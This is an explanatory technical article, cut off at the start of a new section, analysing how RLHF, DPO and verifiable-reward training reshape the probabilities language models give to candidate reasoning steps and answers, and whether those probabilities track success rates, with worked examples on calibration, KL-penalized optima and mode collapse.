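# How RLHF and reasoning-focused RL reshape the probabilities of candidate answers and steps

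## Reading a step's probability as its chance of success

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling routine then picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Models that solve mathematics or logic problems usually write out a chain of reasoning before the answer, so these probabilities also cover the possible next steps in an argument. Some researchers read a step's probability as an estimate of its chance of success. On that reading, a step with probability 0.8 will probably lead to a correct answer, and one with probability 0.05 probably won't.

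A base model has learned only to predict text. Most models in public use are then trained further, toward outputs that people prefer or answers that an automatic checker accepts, and this usually concentrates the probability on fewer options. A step's probability may rise from 0.6 to 0.98 while its chance of leading to a right answer rises much less, or not at all. The probabilities might still rank the steps correctly, but this isn't guaranteed.

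### From tokens to steps

The last layer of the model turns its hidden state (a long list of numbers that encodes the text so far) into one score per token. The softmax function converts the scores *z* into probabilities that are all positive and add up to one:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A reasoning step usually spans several tokens, and its probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. If a step has three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, the step as written has probability 0.432. Each extra token multiplies the product by another number below one, so a wordy phrasing tends to be less probable than a terse phrasing of the same thought.

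That makes the probability of one string a poor estimate of the probability of a step. "So x = 4", "Therefore x equals 4" and "This gives x = 4" are the same move. From here on, a candidate step means one possible next move with all its wordings counted together, and its probability is the sum over those wordings. Suppose move A has a single common wording with probability 0.30, and move B has three, with probabilities 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. The most probable string belongs to A, but B is the more probable step, at 0.45 against 0.30. Free text allows too many wordings to list, so a researcher has to sample many continuations and group those that make the same move.

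The success rate of a step is the share of continuations from that step that end in a correct answer. The model writing the continuations has to be specified, because a strong one can recover from a poor step that would lead a weak one to a wrong answer. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a policy gives each possible next action a probability, and a value function gives the expected reward from a given point onward. A language model is a policy. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the value of a step is its success rate. Reading a step's probability as its chance of success therefore assumes that the policy can also serve as a value function, although the two are distinct and some algorithms train a separate network for each.

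### Three kinds of further training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and a separate reward model learns to predict which they prefer. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of outputs that the reward model scores highly. A penalty usually keeps the trained model close to a reference model, which is a fixed copy of the model from the start of this training.

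Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons but needs no separate reward model. Training on its loss function raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model's probabilities.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preference with an automatic check, such as comparing the model's answer to a math problem with the known answer. The model writes several solutions, the checker marks them, and the update makes the tokens of correct solutions more probable and those of incorrect solutions less probable. Developers use RLVR to train models for long chains of reasoning.

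### The implicit value function in Coconut

The clearest statement of the value reading concerns a model that had none of these three kinds of training. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". For its first reasoning steps, the model feeds its last hidden state straight back in as the next input instead of writing the steps in words. Each such pass is called a "continuous thought" or latent thought. After a fixed number of them, the model returns to ordinary text.

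They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on their own puzzle set, ProsQA. In each puzzle, the model reads statements about invented categories ("Every grimpus is a rorpus") that form a directed graph, and must decide which of two categories an individual belongs to. Answering takes up to six steps along the graph, and many branches lead elsewhere. They first trained the model on complete written solutions. At the *k*-th stage, they replaced the first *k* written steps with *k* latent thoughts, and the model learned to predict the remaining text.

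To see what the latent thoughts held, Hao and colleagues interrupted them and made the model continue in words. They then calculated the probability of each category the model might name first by multiplying the probabilities of the name's tokens. Every step has the same sentence form, so differences in wording hardly affect these probabilities. In their worked example, Alex has four immediate successors in the graph (lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus). After one thought, lempus was the most probable at 0.33. After two thoughts, the candidates were the nodes one step further on, and rorpus, which follows grimpus rather than lempus, was the most probable at 0.87. Hao and colleagues called these probabilities an "implicit value function" that estimates each node's potential to reach the right target. They likened the process to breadth-first search, which explores all branches level by level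 before settling on one.

In this example, the estimate gave a misleading ranking at the first fork and became reliable only nearer the goal. When the model had to start writing after one thought, it produced a path that ended at an irrelevant node, but after two thoughts it solved the puzzle.

Hao and colleagues found the same pattern across the test set. They sorted nodes by height, the distance to a leaf (a node with nothing beyond it), though they define height as the longest such distance in one place and the shortest in another. Near the leaves, nodes that could reach the target got high probabilities and the others got low ones. Further up, the probabilities distinguished the two groups less clearly. They attribute this to nodes near the end having fewer continuations to consider.

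This is rather coarse evidence about ranking. A step counts as "correct" here if the graph contains a path from it to the target. That differs from a measured success rate, because a model can reach a node with such a path and still choose a wrong step afterward. No one checked whether steps with probability 0.33 succeeded a third of the time.

Coconut was trained on correct worked solutions with cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicting text. This loss pulls the model's probabilities toward the frequencies in the training data, so a model that imitates these solutions well will favour steps that lead to the target. RLHF and RLVR optimize a reward instead, so the Coconut result does not automatically apply to models trained with them.

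### Doubts about the decoded steps

During 2026 several groups asked whether the steps decoded from Coconut reflect reasoning that the model uses. There was already some reason for doubt in the original ablations. Coconut answered 97.0% of ProsQA questions correctly, but a version with the same staged training and no latent thoughts reached 95.5%, and one with fixed filler tokens in place of the thoughts reached 96.6%.

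Trained models also often keep their accuracy when their latent thoughts are removed. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, measured 99.0% accuracy for a fine-tuned GPT-2 both with and without its latent thoughts. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared four latent-reasoning methods in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, and three of them, including Coconut, kept almost all their ProsQA accuracy with zero latent steps. They also added heavy random noise to the latent state just before the answer. Coconut's accuracy on GPT-2 fell from 97.8% to 89.0%, while the accuracy of a model that reasons in words fell from 81.0% to zero with the same noise.

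The probe is also weak evidence of search. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) repeated it with controls in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. Coconut again showed rising probability on nodes that lead to the target, but so did a model with the same staged training that used learned filler tokens and fed no hidden states back. When they kept the feedback but disturbed the order of the training stages, the pattern reversed. The pattern therefore seems to come from the training schedule, not the recurrent thoughts. Their own Coconut model scored 98.0% with thoughts and 97.8% without.

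What the model does instead is less certain. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues projected the hidden state at each latent position directly onto the vocabulary and found that the final answer dominated from the start, rather than after the intermediate nodes. They infer that the model gets the answer in one pass over the question and then copies it forward. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, interpret Coconut's published figures the same way and argue that the leading candidate is already the final answer. That can't be true of every case, because in the Alex example the early leader was a node that the model later dropped. The two probes also measure different things. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' decodes the latent state directly, while Coconut's makes the model produce a next step in words, which pushes it toward a neighbouring node.

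In *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) identified cues that could allow such a shortcut. Because of how ProsQA generates its graphs, the correct answer tends to have fewer incoming edges than the wrong one, and the first step toward it tends to have fewer incoming and more outgoing edges than the alternatives. A model can use these counts without following any path. When Cheng and Zhang changed the counts without changing the correct path, models that answered directly or after filler tokens lost much of their accuracy, and a model that reasoned in words often chose the wrong first step.

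The results from Cheng and Zhang's latent models, however, are more favourable to Coconut. These models were mostly unaffected by the cues. Cheng and Zhang trained them from random initial weights, instead of fine-tuning GPT-2, on puzzles of three to six steps, and they held up better than the other models on puzzles of seven to twelve. Transplanting a latent state from one puzzle into a matched one could switch the answer, and changes deeper in the graph required a later latent state, as expected if the model searches outward step by step. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues saw a similar contrast. A two-layer model trained from scratch dropped from 94.5% to 13.8% without its thoughts, and its intermediate states gave the correct next node the most probability while leaving some on the alternatives.

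Even in such models, the probabilities do not steadily improve. In *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked the decoded candidates in a Coconut model that works on symbols instead of words. Support spread outward through the graph, as in a search, until the correct answer had the most, but further latent steps sometimes put another candidate ahead. To decide when to stop, they sampled answers at each depth to measure success and trained a small separate estimator to predict how much improvement was left, rather than relying on the candidate probabilities alone. With this stopping rule, a GPT-2 Coconut model improved from 71.7% to 78.9% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems.

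On grade-school mathematics, unlike on ProsQA, even the fine-tuned models need their latent thoughts. The Coconut model of Aswal and colleagues scored 35.7% with them and 7.7% without. Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded a valid worked solution from the latent states in 65% to 93% of the problems their models got right, when they allowed numbers from the question as operands. They call this evidence correlational.

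Cui and colleagues tested an improved version of Coconut on these problems. They sampled 100 completions per problem after five latent steps and compared them with 100 that followed five written steps. At least one completion was correct for 69.1% of problems after latent steps and 44.1% after written steps, but the most frequent answer was correct for only 39.4% after latent steps, compared with 43.6% after written ones. This bears directly on the value reading because a good value function would have ranked the correct answer first.

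Most of these objections concern mechanism, and a step's probability can predict success whatever mechanism produced it. The filler-token model of Aswal and colleagues also gave rising probability to the right nodes, so the correlation is robust to that extent. But if a model already has the answer after one pass over the question, a step's probability follows from that answer and doesn't estimate the step's chance of success. The blurring with height would then need a different explanation from the one Hao and colleagues gave. There would also be no reason to expect the correlation to hold on problems too hard to solve in one pass, which are the problems people train reasoning models to solve.

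### Calibration, ECE, AUROC, entropy and temperature

Here, confidence means the probability attached to an answer. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers given at 70% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from this. It groups answers with similar confidence, then averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero.

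AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on how the confidences are ranked. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means every correct answer outranks every wrong one, and random confidences would give 0.5.

Suppose a model answers five questions with confidence 0.90 and gets four right, then answers another five with confidence 0.60 and gets two right. Further training changes none of the answers and only inflates the confidences, to 0.99 and 0.80.

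| | Correct | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five questions | 4 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Five questions | 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| ECE | | 0.15 | 0.295 |
| AUROC | | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Before training, the gaps are 0.10 and 0.20, so the ECE is 0.15. Six correct answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs for the AUROC. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. Inflation nearly doubles the ECE but doesn't change the AUROC, because the answers keep the same ranking. Conversely, a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.60 and gets 60% of them right has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

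Entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, measures how evenly probability is spread over the options, regardless of which are right. Four candidate steps with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 have an entropy of 1.28, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four equally likely options. If one option has all the probability, the entropy is zero.

The temperature setting changes the spread without retraining. It divides every score by a number *T* before the softmax, so a *T* below 1 sharpens the distribution and a *T* above 1 flattens it. At *T* = 0.5, the four probabilities above become 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03, and the entropy drops to 1.08.

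Temperature never changes the order of single tokens, but it can change the order of steps, because a step's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its wordings. In the earlier example, move A has one wording at 0.30, and move B has wordings at 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, which total 0.45. If each wording is treated as a single option, halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the results. A's share is then proportional to 0.090 and B's to 0.0725, so A overtakes B even though the order of the wordings hasn't changed. Training that sharpens a distribution in the same way could also reorder steps while seeming only to make the model's outputs less random.

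### Three claims under one name

The statement that a model's probabilities "reflect" its chance of success can mean three different things:

1. *Equality*: the probability of a step or an answer equals its success rate.
2. *Step order*: at a given point in a given problem, the more probable candidate steps have the higher success rates.
3. *Question order*: across different problems, the answers given with more confidence are more often right.

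Equality is the strongest reading, but it often cannot hold for steps, because the probabilities of rival steps must add up to one and their success rates need not. If two ways of starting a proof each succeed nine times in ten, a model cannot give both of them 0.9. Equality makes sense where exactly one option can succeed, as with final answers when only one is right. ECE tests equality only leniently because it averages over groups, so the model that gives every question 0.60 passes.

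Step order is the claim that matters to anyone who wants to use the probabilities to guide them through a problem, and it is closest to what Hao and colleagues had in mind. Their comparison of nodes by height supports it near the leaves, but the test is loose because it pools nodes from different puzzles instead of comparing competing steps at the same fork.

Question order can hold while step order fails completely. For example, an easy problem might have two possible first steps with success rates of 0.95 and 0.90, and a hard problem might have two with rates of 0.30 and 0.10. A model that puts 0.80 on the worse step of the easy problem and 0.55 on the worse step of the hard one favors the worse step both times. But its confidence is higher on the problem where success is more likely, so its AUROC over many such pairs of problems would be excellent.

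An AUROC computed across questions tests only how well the model's confidence ranks questions, so a high value may show only that it separates easy problems from hard ones. To test how well probabilities rank steps, one has to sample rollouts (continuations to the end) from each candidate step at a single point in a single problem, then compare the steps' success rates with their probabilities.

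## What the training objectives imply about probabilities

Each kind of training optimizes a numerical objective, and for the common objectives one can calculate which probabilities would score best. No real model reaches that optimum, but knowing it helps explain a mismatch between probabilities and success rates, because one can tell whether perfect training would have removed the mismatch or produced it.

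### Cross-entropy and the frequencies of text

Cross-entropy loss for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a phrase continues with one word in 70% of texts and with another in 30%, a model that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. With 0.9 and 0.1, the average rises to 0.76 because the loss on the rarer word is much higher. The average is lowest at 0.7 and 0.3, so the best possible model under cross-entropy reproduces the frequencies of its training text.

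The excess over the lowest possible loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q), where p is the true distribution and q is the model's. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) shows formally that the divergence grows without limit as the model's probability for something that does occur in the text shrinks toward zero. Training on text therefore strongly discourages a model from dropping an option altogether.

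This concerns exact strings, but people usually care about answers, which can be worded in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain how calibrated answers could arise from the same loss. They group outputs by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer, and take the probability of the largest group as the model's confidence. Suppose a model is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them. A simple adjustment on those questions is to multiply the probability of every wording of the leading answer by 6/7 and the probability of everything else by 4/3. This lowers confidence to 60% and reduces the average loss by about 0.02 per question. If training has already found all the easy improvements of this kind, the model must be calibrated.

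Nakkiran and colleagues prove the central step, that a model is calibrated for a given grouping of outputs exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. They call this condition local loss optimality, and it is much weaker than being the best possible model. The rest of their argument is a conjecture with partial proofs. They assume that pretraining finds every adjustment that is easy for the model to learn, so they must then establish which adjustments are easy. A language model generates text token by token, so making all "Paris" answers a seventh less likely requires changing the probabilities starting with the first token. To do that, the model needs a good estimate, before it has written anything, of how likely it is to end up at "Paris", but it needs no information about whether Paris is right.

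A base model can plausibly form such an estimate for a question with a one-word answer. It usually can't for a long calculation, because the answer depends on steps it hasn't written yet. The theory therefore predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly, but gives no reason to expect calibration after a chain of thought or after training on a different objective. Their measurements broadly support this.

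### What calibration means for a middle step

In this theory, calibration means that the model's probabilities agree with the text. If the text pairs questions with correct answers, agreeing with it means being right. For an intermediate step, however, the text shows only what the writer did next, not whether that step was correct.

Suppose 80% of worked solutions to quadratic equations start by factoring and the other 20% by completing the square. A perfectly calibrated model gives factoring a probability of 0.8 because that is how often solutions start that way, even if completing the square leads to the right answer more often.

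How often a step appears in published text is indirectly connected to how often it succeeds, because people tend to publish the attempts that worked. If people try two steps equally often, with success rates of 0.8 and 0.4, and publish only the successes, the better step appears twice as often. In text that leaves out failures, a step's frequency is proportional to how often people try it multiplied by how often it succeeds. A popular step that often fails can therefore appear more often than a reliable one that few people think of.

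### Reward with a KL penalty

RLHF, and RLVR in its standard form, maximizes expected reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference model:

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

Here y is a complete output, r(y) is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The expectation is over outputs sampled from the trained policy π. The KL term is called a reverse KL because the trained policy comes first, whereas cross-entropy training uses a forward KL, in which the data distribution comes first.

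Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof of what maximizes this objective. Since r(y) equals β ln e^(r(y)/β), both terms fit under a single sum:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln [ π(y) / (π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β)) ]

The expression π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) becomes a proper probability distribution after division by its total, Z. Call that distribution π*:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

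The objective then equals β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*). Only the KL term depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. The ideal trained model's probabilities are the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. DPO has the same optimum because its loss is derived from this formula, as Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) explain in *From r to Q*.

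With a checkable problem, the reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. The factor is then e^(1/β) for correct outputs and 1 for the rest. To get the probability of a candidate step, add up all the outputs that begin with it. If q is the step's success rate when the reference model writes the continuations, a share q of that probability gains the factor e^(1/β) and a share 1 − q does not:

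π*(step) ∝ π_ref(step) · (1 − q + q · e^(1/β))

The success rate does appear in the trained model's probability, but only as part of a factor on the reference probability.

### A worked example

Suppose the reference model can start a problem by expanding the brackets, substituting a new variable or factoring. It usually expands, but substituting is twice as likely to succeed.

| | Expand | Substitute | Factor |
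|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Success rate under the reference model | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Trained probability, β = 1 | 0.520 | 0.366 | 0.113 |
| Trained probability, β = 0.25 | 0.442 | 0.432 | 0.126 |
| Trained probability as β → 0 | 0.436 | 0.436 | 0.127 |
| The same, divided by the reference probability | 0.73 | 1.45 | 1.27 |

As β approaches zero, e^(1/β) becomes so large that only the correct outputs matter, and each step's weight becomes proportional to π_ref · q. Expanding gets 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, substituting gets 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and factoring gets 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. These add up to 0.55, the reference model's overall success rate, and dividing by it gives the probabilities in the table. Each is the probability that the reference model started with that step, given that it solved the problem, rather than the probability that starting with that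 step leads to a solution.

As β approaches zero, expanding and substituting approach a tie, with expanding slightly ahead for any β above zero. Factoring, which works 70% of the time, stays far less probable than expanding, which works 40% of the time. Weakening the penalty can't fix this, because a step that succeeds twice as often as its rival can at most double its odds against that rival. If the reference model favors the rival by more than two to one, the rival remains more probable even after perfect training. Ranking steps by probability is therefore an unreliable guide to their success rates even at the optimum, unless the reference model gave the steps similar probabilities to begin with.

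Dividing the trained probabilities by the reference probabilities restores the right order, because it cancels the reference model's existing preferences and leaves a factor that rises with q. In the limit, the ratios are proportional to the success rates. The order is right at every β, so the ratio is a natural candidate for scoring steps, but the algebra applies only if the trained model is close to the optimum.

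These success rates, q, are all the reference model's. When the trained model writes the continuations itself, its success rate from a step is q · e^(1/β) / (1 − q + q · e^(1/β)). At β = 0.25, that is 0.973 after expanding, 0.995 after substituting and 0.992 after factoring. As β approaches zero, the ideal trained model's success rate approaches 1 from every step that offers any chance of success. In that limit, its success rates don't differ between these steps, so the steps' probabilities can't reflect such differences, and they can't all equal the success rates.

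The same formula narrows the differences in success rate between questions. At β = 0.25, a question that the reference model solves 10% of the time reaches 86%, and one it solves 50% of the time reaches 98%. Dymetman points out that reaching 90% success requires a β of about 0.23 if the reference model starts at 10%, and about 0.45 if it starts at 50%. Using one value of β for a whole training set therefore implies a different target success rate for each question.

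### Answers the model can't be sure of

The optimum described so far relies on the checker. It raises the probability of exactly the correct outputs, as if the model could recognize them. On a new question, the model has only what it has learned, which often isn't enough to determine the correct answer.

If a model can't tell a group of questions apart, and "yes" is right for 60% of them and "no" for 40%, cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6. If each correct answer earns a reward of 1, expected reward is highest when the model always says "yes". That earns an average of 0.60 per question, whereas randomly answering "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time earns only 0.52. Maximizing reward therefore makes the model badly calibrated, with a confidence of 1 and an accuracy of 0.6.

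A KL penalty weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. If the reference model is calibrated, the odds of "yes" against "no" at the optimum are 1.5 · e^(0.2/β), so the probability of "yes" is 0.92 at β = 0.1 and 0.99 at β = 0.05. In a second group of questions, where "yes" is right 80% of the time, its probability at β = 0.1 would be 0.999. Confidence exceeds accuracy in both groups, but it is still higher in the group where "yes" is right more often. With no penalty, confidence is exactly 1 in both groups and no longer distinguishes them.

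A policy with zero entropy always picks the same answer. Whether that is a defect depends on the use. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* argues that such a policy is often the right aim because the best action is not random, but concedes that randomness can help when one samples repeatedly without memory. The argument is sound for someone who wants one answer. But the policy's probabilities can't be read as chances of being right, because the leading option always gets a probability of 1.

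### Preference collapse

The usual reward model in RLHF assumes that people prefer output 1 to output 2 with probability e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the outputs' rewards, so a small majority corresponds to a small difference in reward. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) asked in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* whether a perfectly trained model would reproduce this split in preferences.

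Without a KL penalty, RLHF doesn't preserve the split in human preferences. If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer the other, the first has a slightly higher reward, and the optimal model always produces it. With a KL penalty of weight β = 1, the optimal model's odds of producing one response over the other equal the reference model's odds multiplied by the odds that people prefer it. Suppose the reference model favours the first response by 90 to 10. If 60% of people prefer that response, the optimal model gives it 93% of the pair's probability. If only 40% prefer it, the model still gives it 86%.

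As the reference split approaches 100 to 0, human preferences stop mattering, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. It persists even if the reward model is perfect or the KL divergence is replaced with another from the same family. Weakening the penalty instead exaggerates human preferences. At β = 0.1, with an even reference split, a 60 to 40 preference becomes 98 to 2.

To see whether such lopsided splits occur, they sampled two responses per prompt with the openly available language models Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model's split was very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that differences in response length are partly responsible. If so, some of the imbalance comes from the particular wordings sampled and might shrink if one added up the probabilities of all the wordings of each answer, which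 they didn't do.

Their alternative replaces most of the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, so that probabilities among fluent responses become proportional to e^r and match the reward model's preferences. This reduced the divergence between the language model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. Even with a perfect match, a response's probability would reflect only how many people like it, which for a reasoning step is different from the chance of reaching a correct answer.

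### Reward without a penalty

Some developers of RLVR methods drop the KL penalty because they think it holds back long chains of reasoning. Dymetman shows that with a 0/1 reward, this leaves the optimum undetermined. Any model that writes only correct solutions earns the maximum average reward of 1, whether it always writes the same one or spreads its probability over a thousand. In the example above, a model could put probability 1 on either expanding the brackets or factoring and be optimal, as long as it finished correctly. The probabilities of different steps that lead to correct solutions would then depend on the starting point and the path of training, since the objective doesn't fix them.

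Making the penalty very small is different from removing it. As β shrinks toward zero, the optimal policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model's distribution with the wrong outputs removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one. This is the always-correct policy closest to the reference model. It preserves the relative probabilities of correct outputs, which is why the worked example gave 0.436, 0.436 and 0.127.

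A real network may be unable to represent the filtered model. Dymetman gives the example of a small language model that writes sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its last token equals its first. The trained policy chooses the third token based only on the second, so it cannot follow the rule in general and can be reliably correct only by limiting itself to special cases such as 0-0-0. At β = 0.2, the optimized policy puts 97% of its probability on 0-0-0, 1-1-1 and 2-2-2, whereas the filtered model would give about half its probability to the other six correct sequences. At β = 0.1, the optimized policy puts 97% on 0-0-0 alone.

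The checker gives 0-0-0 and 1-1-1 the same reward, so the 97% is not evidence that either is better. The same restricted family contains policies much closer to the filtered model, but they are far less accurate, and one is correct only 39% of the time. In this small model, the policy becomes accurate by collapsing. Dymetman extends this to large language models as a qualitative prediction, without a formal guarantee. He also reports collapse at small β in a version that could represent the filtered model, because the gradient steps led away from it.

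### Is mode collapse built into the objective?

Researchers disagree about how much of this the objective itself explains. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, put the blame there. They compare any two outputs under π*:

ln [π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = ln [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

If the reference model assigns two outputs the same probability, a reward difference of 0.1 at β = 0.001, a value the paper describes as common, makes the better one e^100 (more than 10^43) times as probable. This case applies to graded rewards such as those of RLHF, where two good answers rarely score the same. With such rewards, β determines whether a higher-reward output becomes more probable than one the reference model favors. In one of the paper's simulations, outputs with rewards of 1.0 and 0.75 should switch order of probability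 at a β of about 0.13, and the switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10.

With 0/1 rewards, the reward term cancels in the ratio of two correct outputs' probabilities, so the ratio stays what it was in the reference model, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse too, because they use a demanding definition that calls a distribution multimodal only if every high-reward output has high probability. The ideal model doesn't even out the probabilities of correct outputs, but it concentrates no more among them than the reference model did. In the worked example, its distribution over the three steps even becomes more evenly spread, with entropy rising from 0.90 to 0.99. So if a model trained with 0/1 rewards and a KL penalty narrows its choice among correct solutions well beyond the reference model's, the ideal optimum doesn't explain the narrowing. The remaining explanations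 are limited capacity, uncertainty about the answer, and the course of optimization.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It argues that if the reference model gives every action some probability, so does π*, and the policy therefore "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". This is literally true, because no probability reaches zero, but it offers little protection in practice, since an option with odds of 10^43 to 1 against it will never be sampled.

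Researchers also disagree about how much the direction of the KL divergence matters. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) attributes lost diversity to the reverse KL, which allows a policy to cover only part of its target. GX-Chen and colleagues reply in effect that a flexible enough model reaches the target in either direction, so the target's shape matters more. Both can be right, since the reverse KL can reduce diversity when a model isn't flexible enough to match its target, as with Dymetman's three-token policy, which drops most of its target for that reason.

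GX-Chen and colleagues also derive the optimum when the penalty uses the forward KL, which earlier work suggests GRPO, a widely used RLVR algorithm, may have estimated by accident. The optimum becomes β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to one. All correct outputs still share one multiplier, and all wrong outputs share another. A step's probability is therefore again its reference probability times a factor that rises with q, and for small β the three steps in the example again have probabilities of 0.436, 0.436 and 0.127.

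Getting different probabilities requires changing the target. GX-Chen and colleagues propose adding a bonus to the reward of correct outputs that the reference model finds unlikely, large enough to make all correct outputs equally probable. A step's probability would then reflect how many correct outputs begin with it, which still isn't its success rate. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to supporting the value reading. It divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, which makes probability proportional to reward at the optimum, unlike in standard RLHF and RLVR. If the outcomes were our three steps, with their reference success rates as rewards, the probabilities would be 0.21, 0.42 and 0.37.

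### "Your language model is secretly a Q-function"

The strongest theoretical claim for the value reading is the subtitle of a paper by Rafailov and colleagues, "From r to Q*: Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function". In reinforcement learning, a Q-function gives the total future reward expected after a particular action in a particular situation. If a language model's probabilities encoded a Q-function, they would contain an estimate of the future reward expected after each possible next token.

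They treat the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. Under a KL-penalized objective, the optimal policy satisfies

π*(a|s) = e^((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β), with V(s) = β ln Σ e^(Q(s,a)/β)

This is the softmax with temperature β. The scores that a language model computes before its softmax have the same form as Q, up to a constant. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, for a fixed reference model, reward functions and these Q-functions correspond one to one. Any language model is therefore the optimal soft Q-function for some reward.

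"Soft" means that the value includes the penalty terms as well as the reward. In the worked example, the value of the position after a step is β ln(1 − q + q · e^(1/β)). With a very strong penalty this is close to q, the reference model's success rate, and with a very weak one it approaches 1 for every step. At β = 0.25, it is 0.78 after expanding, 0.95 after substituting and 0.91 after factoring, which ranks the steps correctly. But Q also includes β ln π_ref(step), which penalizes steps that the reference model rarely takes. Adding that term gives 0.65, 0.64 and 0.34, which puts expanding first again, and the probabilities have the same order because they depend on Q.

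The identity also holds for every softmax policy. Any such policy π is optimal if the reward for each token is β ln(π/π_ref), because multiplying the reference model's probabilities by exp(reward/β) then gives π. This is true of a model that solves every problem, one with random weights and one that always prefers wrong steps. The last is an optimal Q-function for a reward that favors wrong steps. The identity is therefore no evidence that a model's probabilities track correctness. Rafailov and colleagues note that the implied reward "may not be smooth or well-behaved".

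The scores don't give absolute values either. Adding the same number to every score at one position shifts all the apparent values but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Two forks can therefore both have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, even if the first fork almost always leads to a good outcome and the second almost never does.

A base model can be interpreted as following a reward for resembling its training text. In *LC-ERD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) assume that pretrained scores are a soft Q-function and claim that next-token training is equivalent to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. They conclude that this reward measures statistical likelihood instead of sound deduction, a problem they call "mimetic bias". Their method adds a signal from sampled solutions whose final answers pass a check.

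DPO fits a reward to human preferences. For each token, β ln(π*/π_ref), the scaled log ratio of trained to reference probabilities, equals the token's immediate reward plus the change in V. This is the token's advantage, or how much choosing it improves on the value of the preceding position, measured by whatever the comparisons rewarded. If the people who made the comparisons liked confident explanations, tokens that lead to such explanations would have a high advantage.

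*Direct Value Optimization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) trains the ratio to reflect correctness. The method estimates the value of each reasoning step, either with a tree search over sampled solutions or with a separate network trained on final outcomes. It then adjusts the model until β ln(π/π_ref) for each step matches the change in estimated value. Three rounds of this raised the accuracy of Llama3-8B-Instruct from 74.6% to 80.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and from 22.5% to 26.5% on the harder MATH. The gain shows that step values are a useful training signal, but accuracy alone doesn't establish that the finished model's ratios are good estimates of them.

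## Calibration of answer probabilities before and after preference tuning

In theory, a model trained only to maximize reward becomes too confident whenever it can't work out the answer. Real training stops well before the model maximizes reward, so the size of the effect has to be measured. The usual method is to ask a model the same questions before and after tuning, and each time compare its confidence in its answers with how often they are right.

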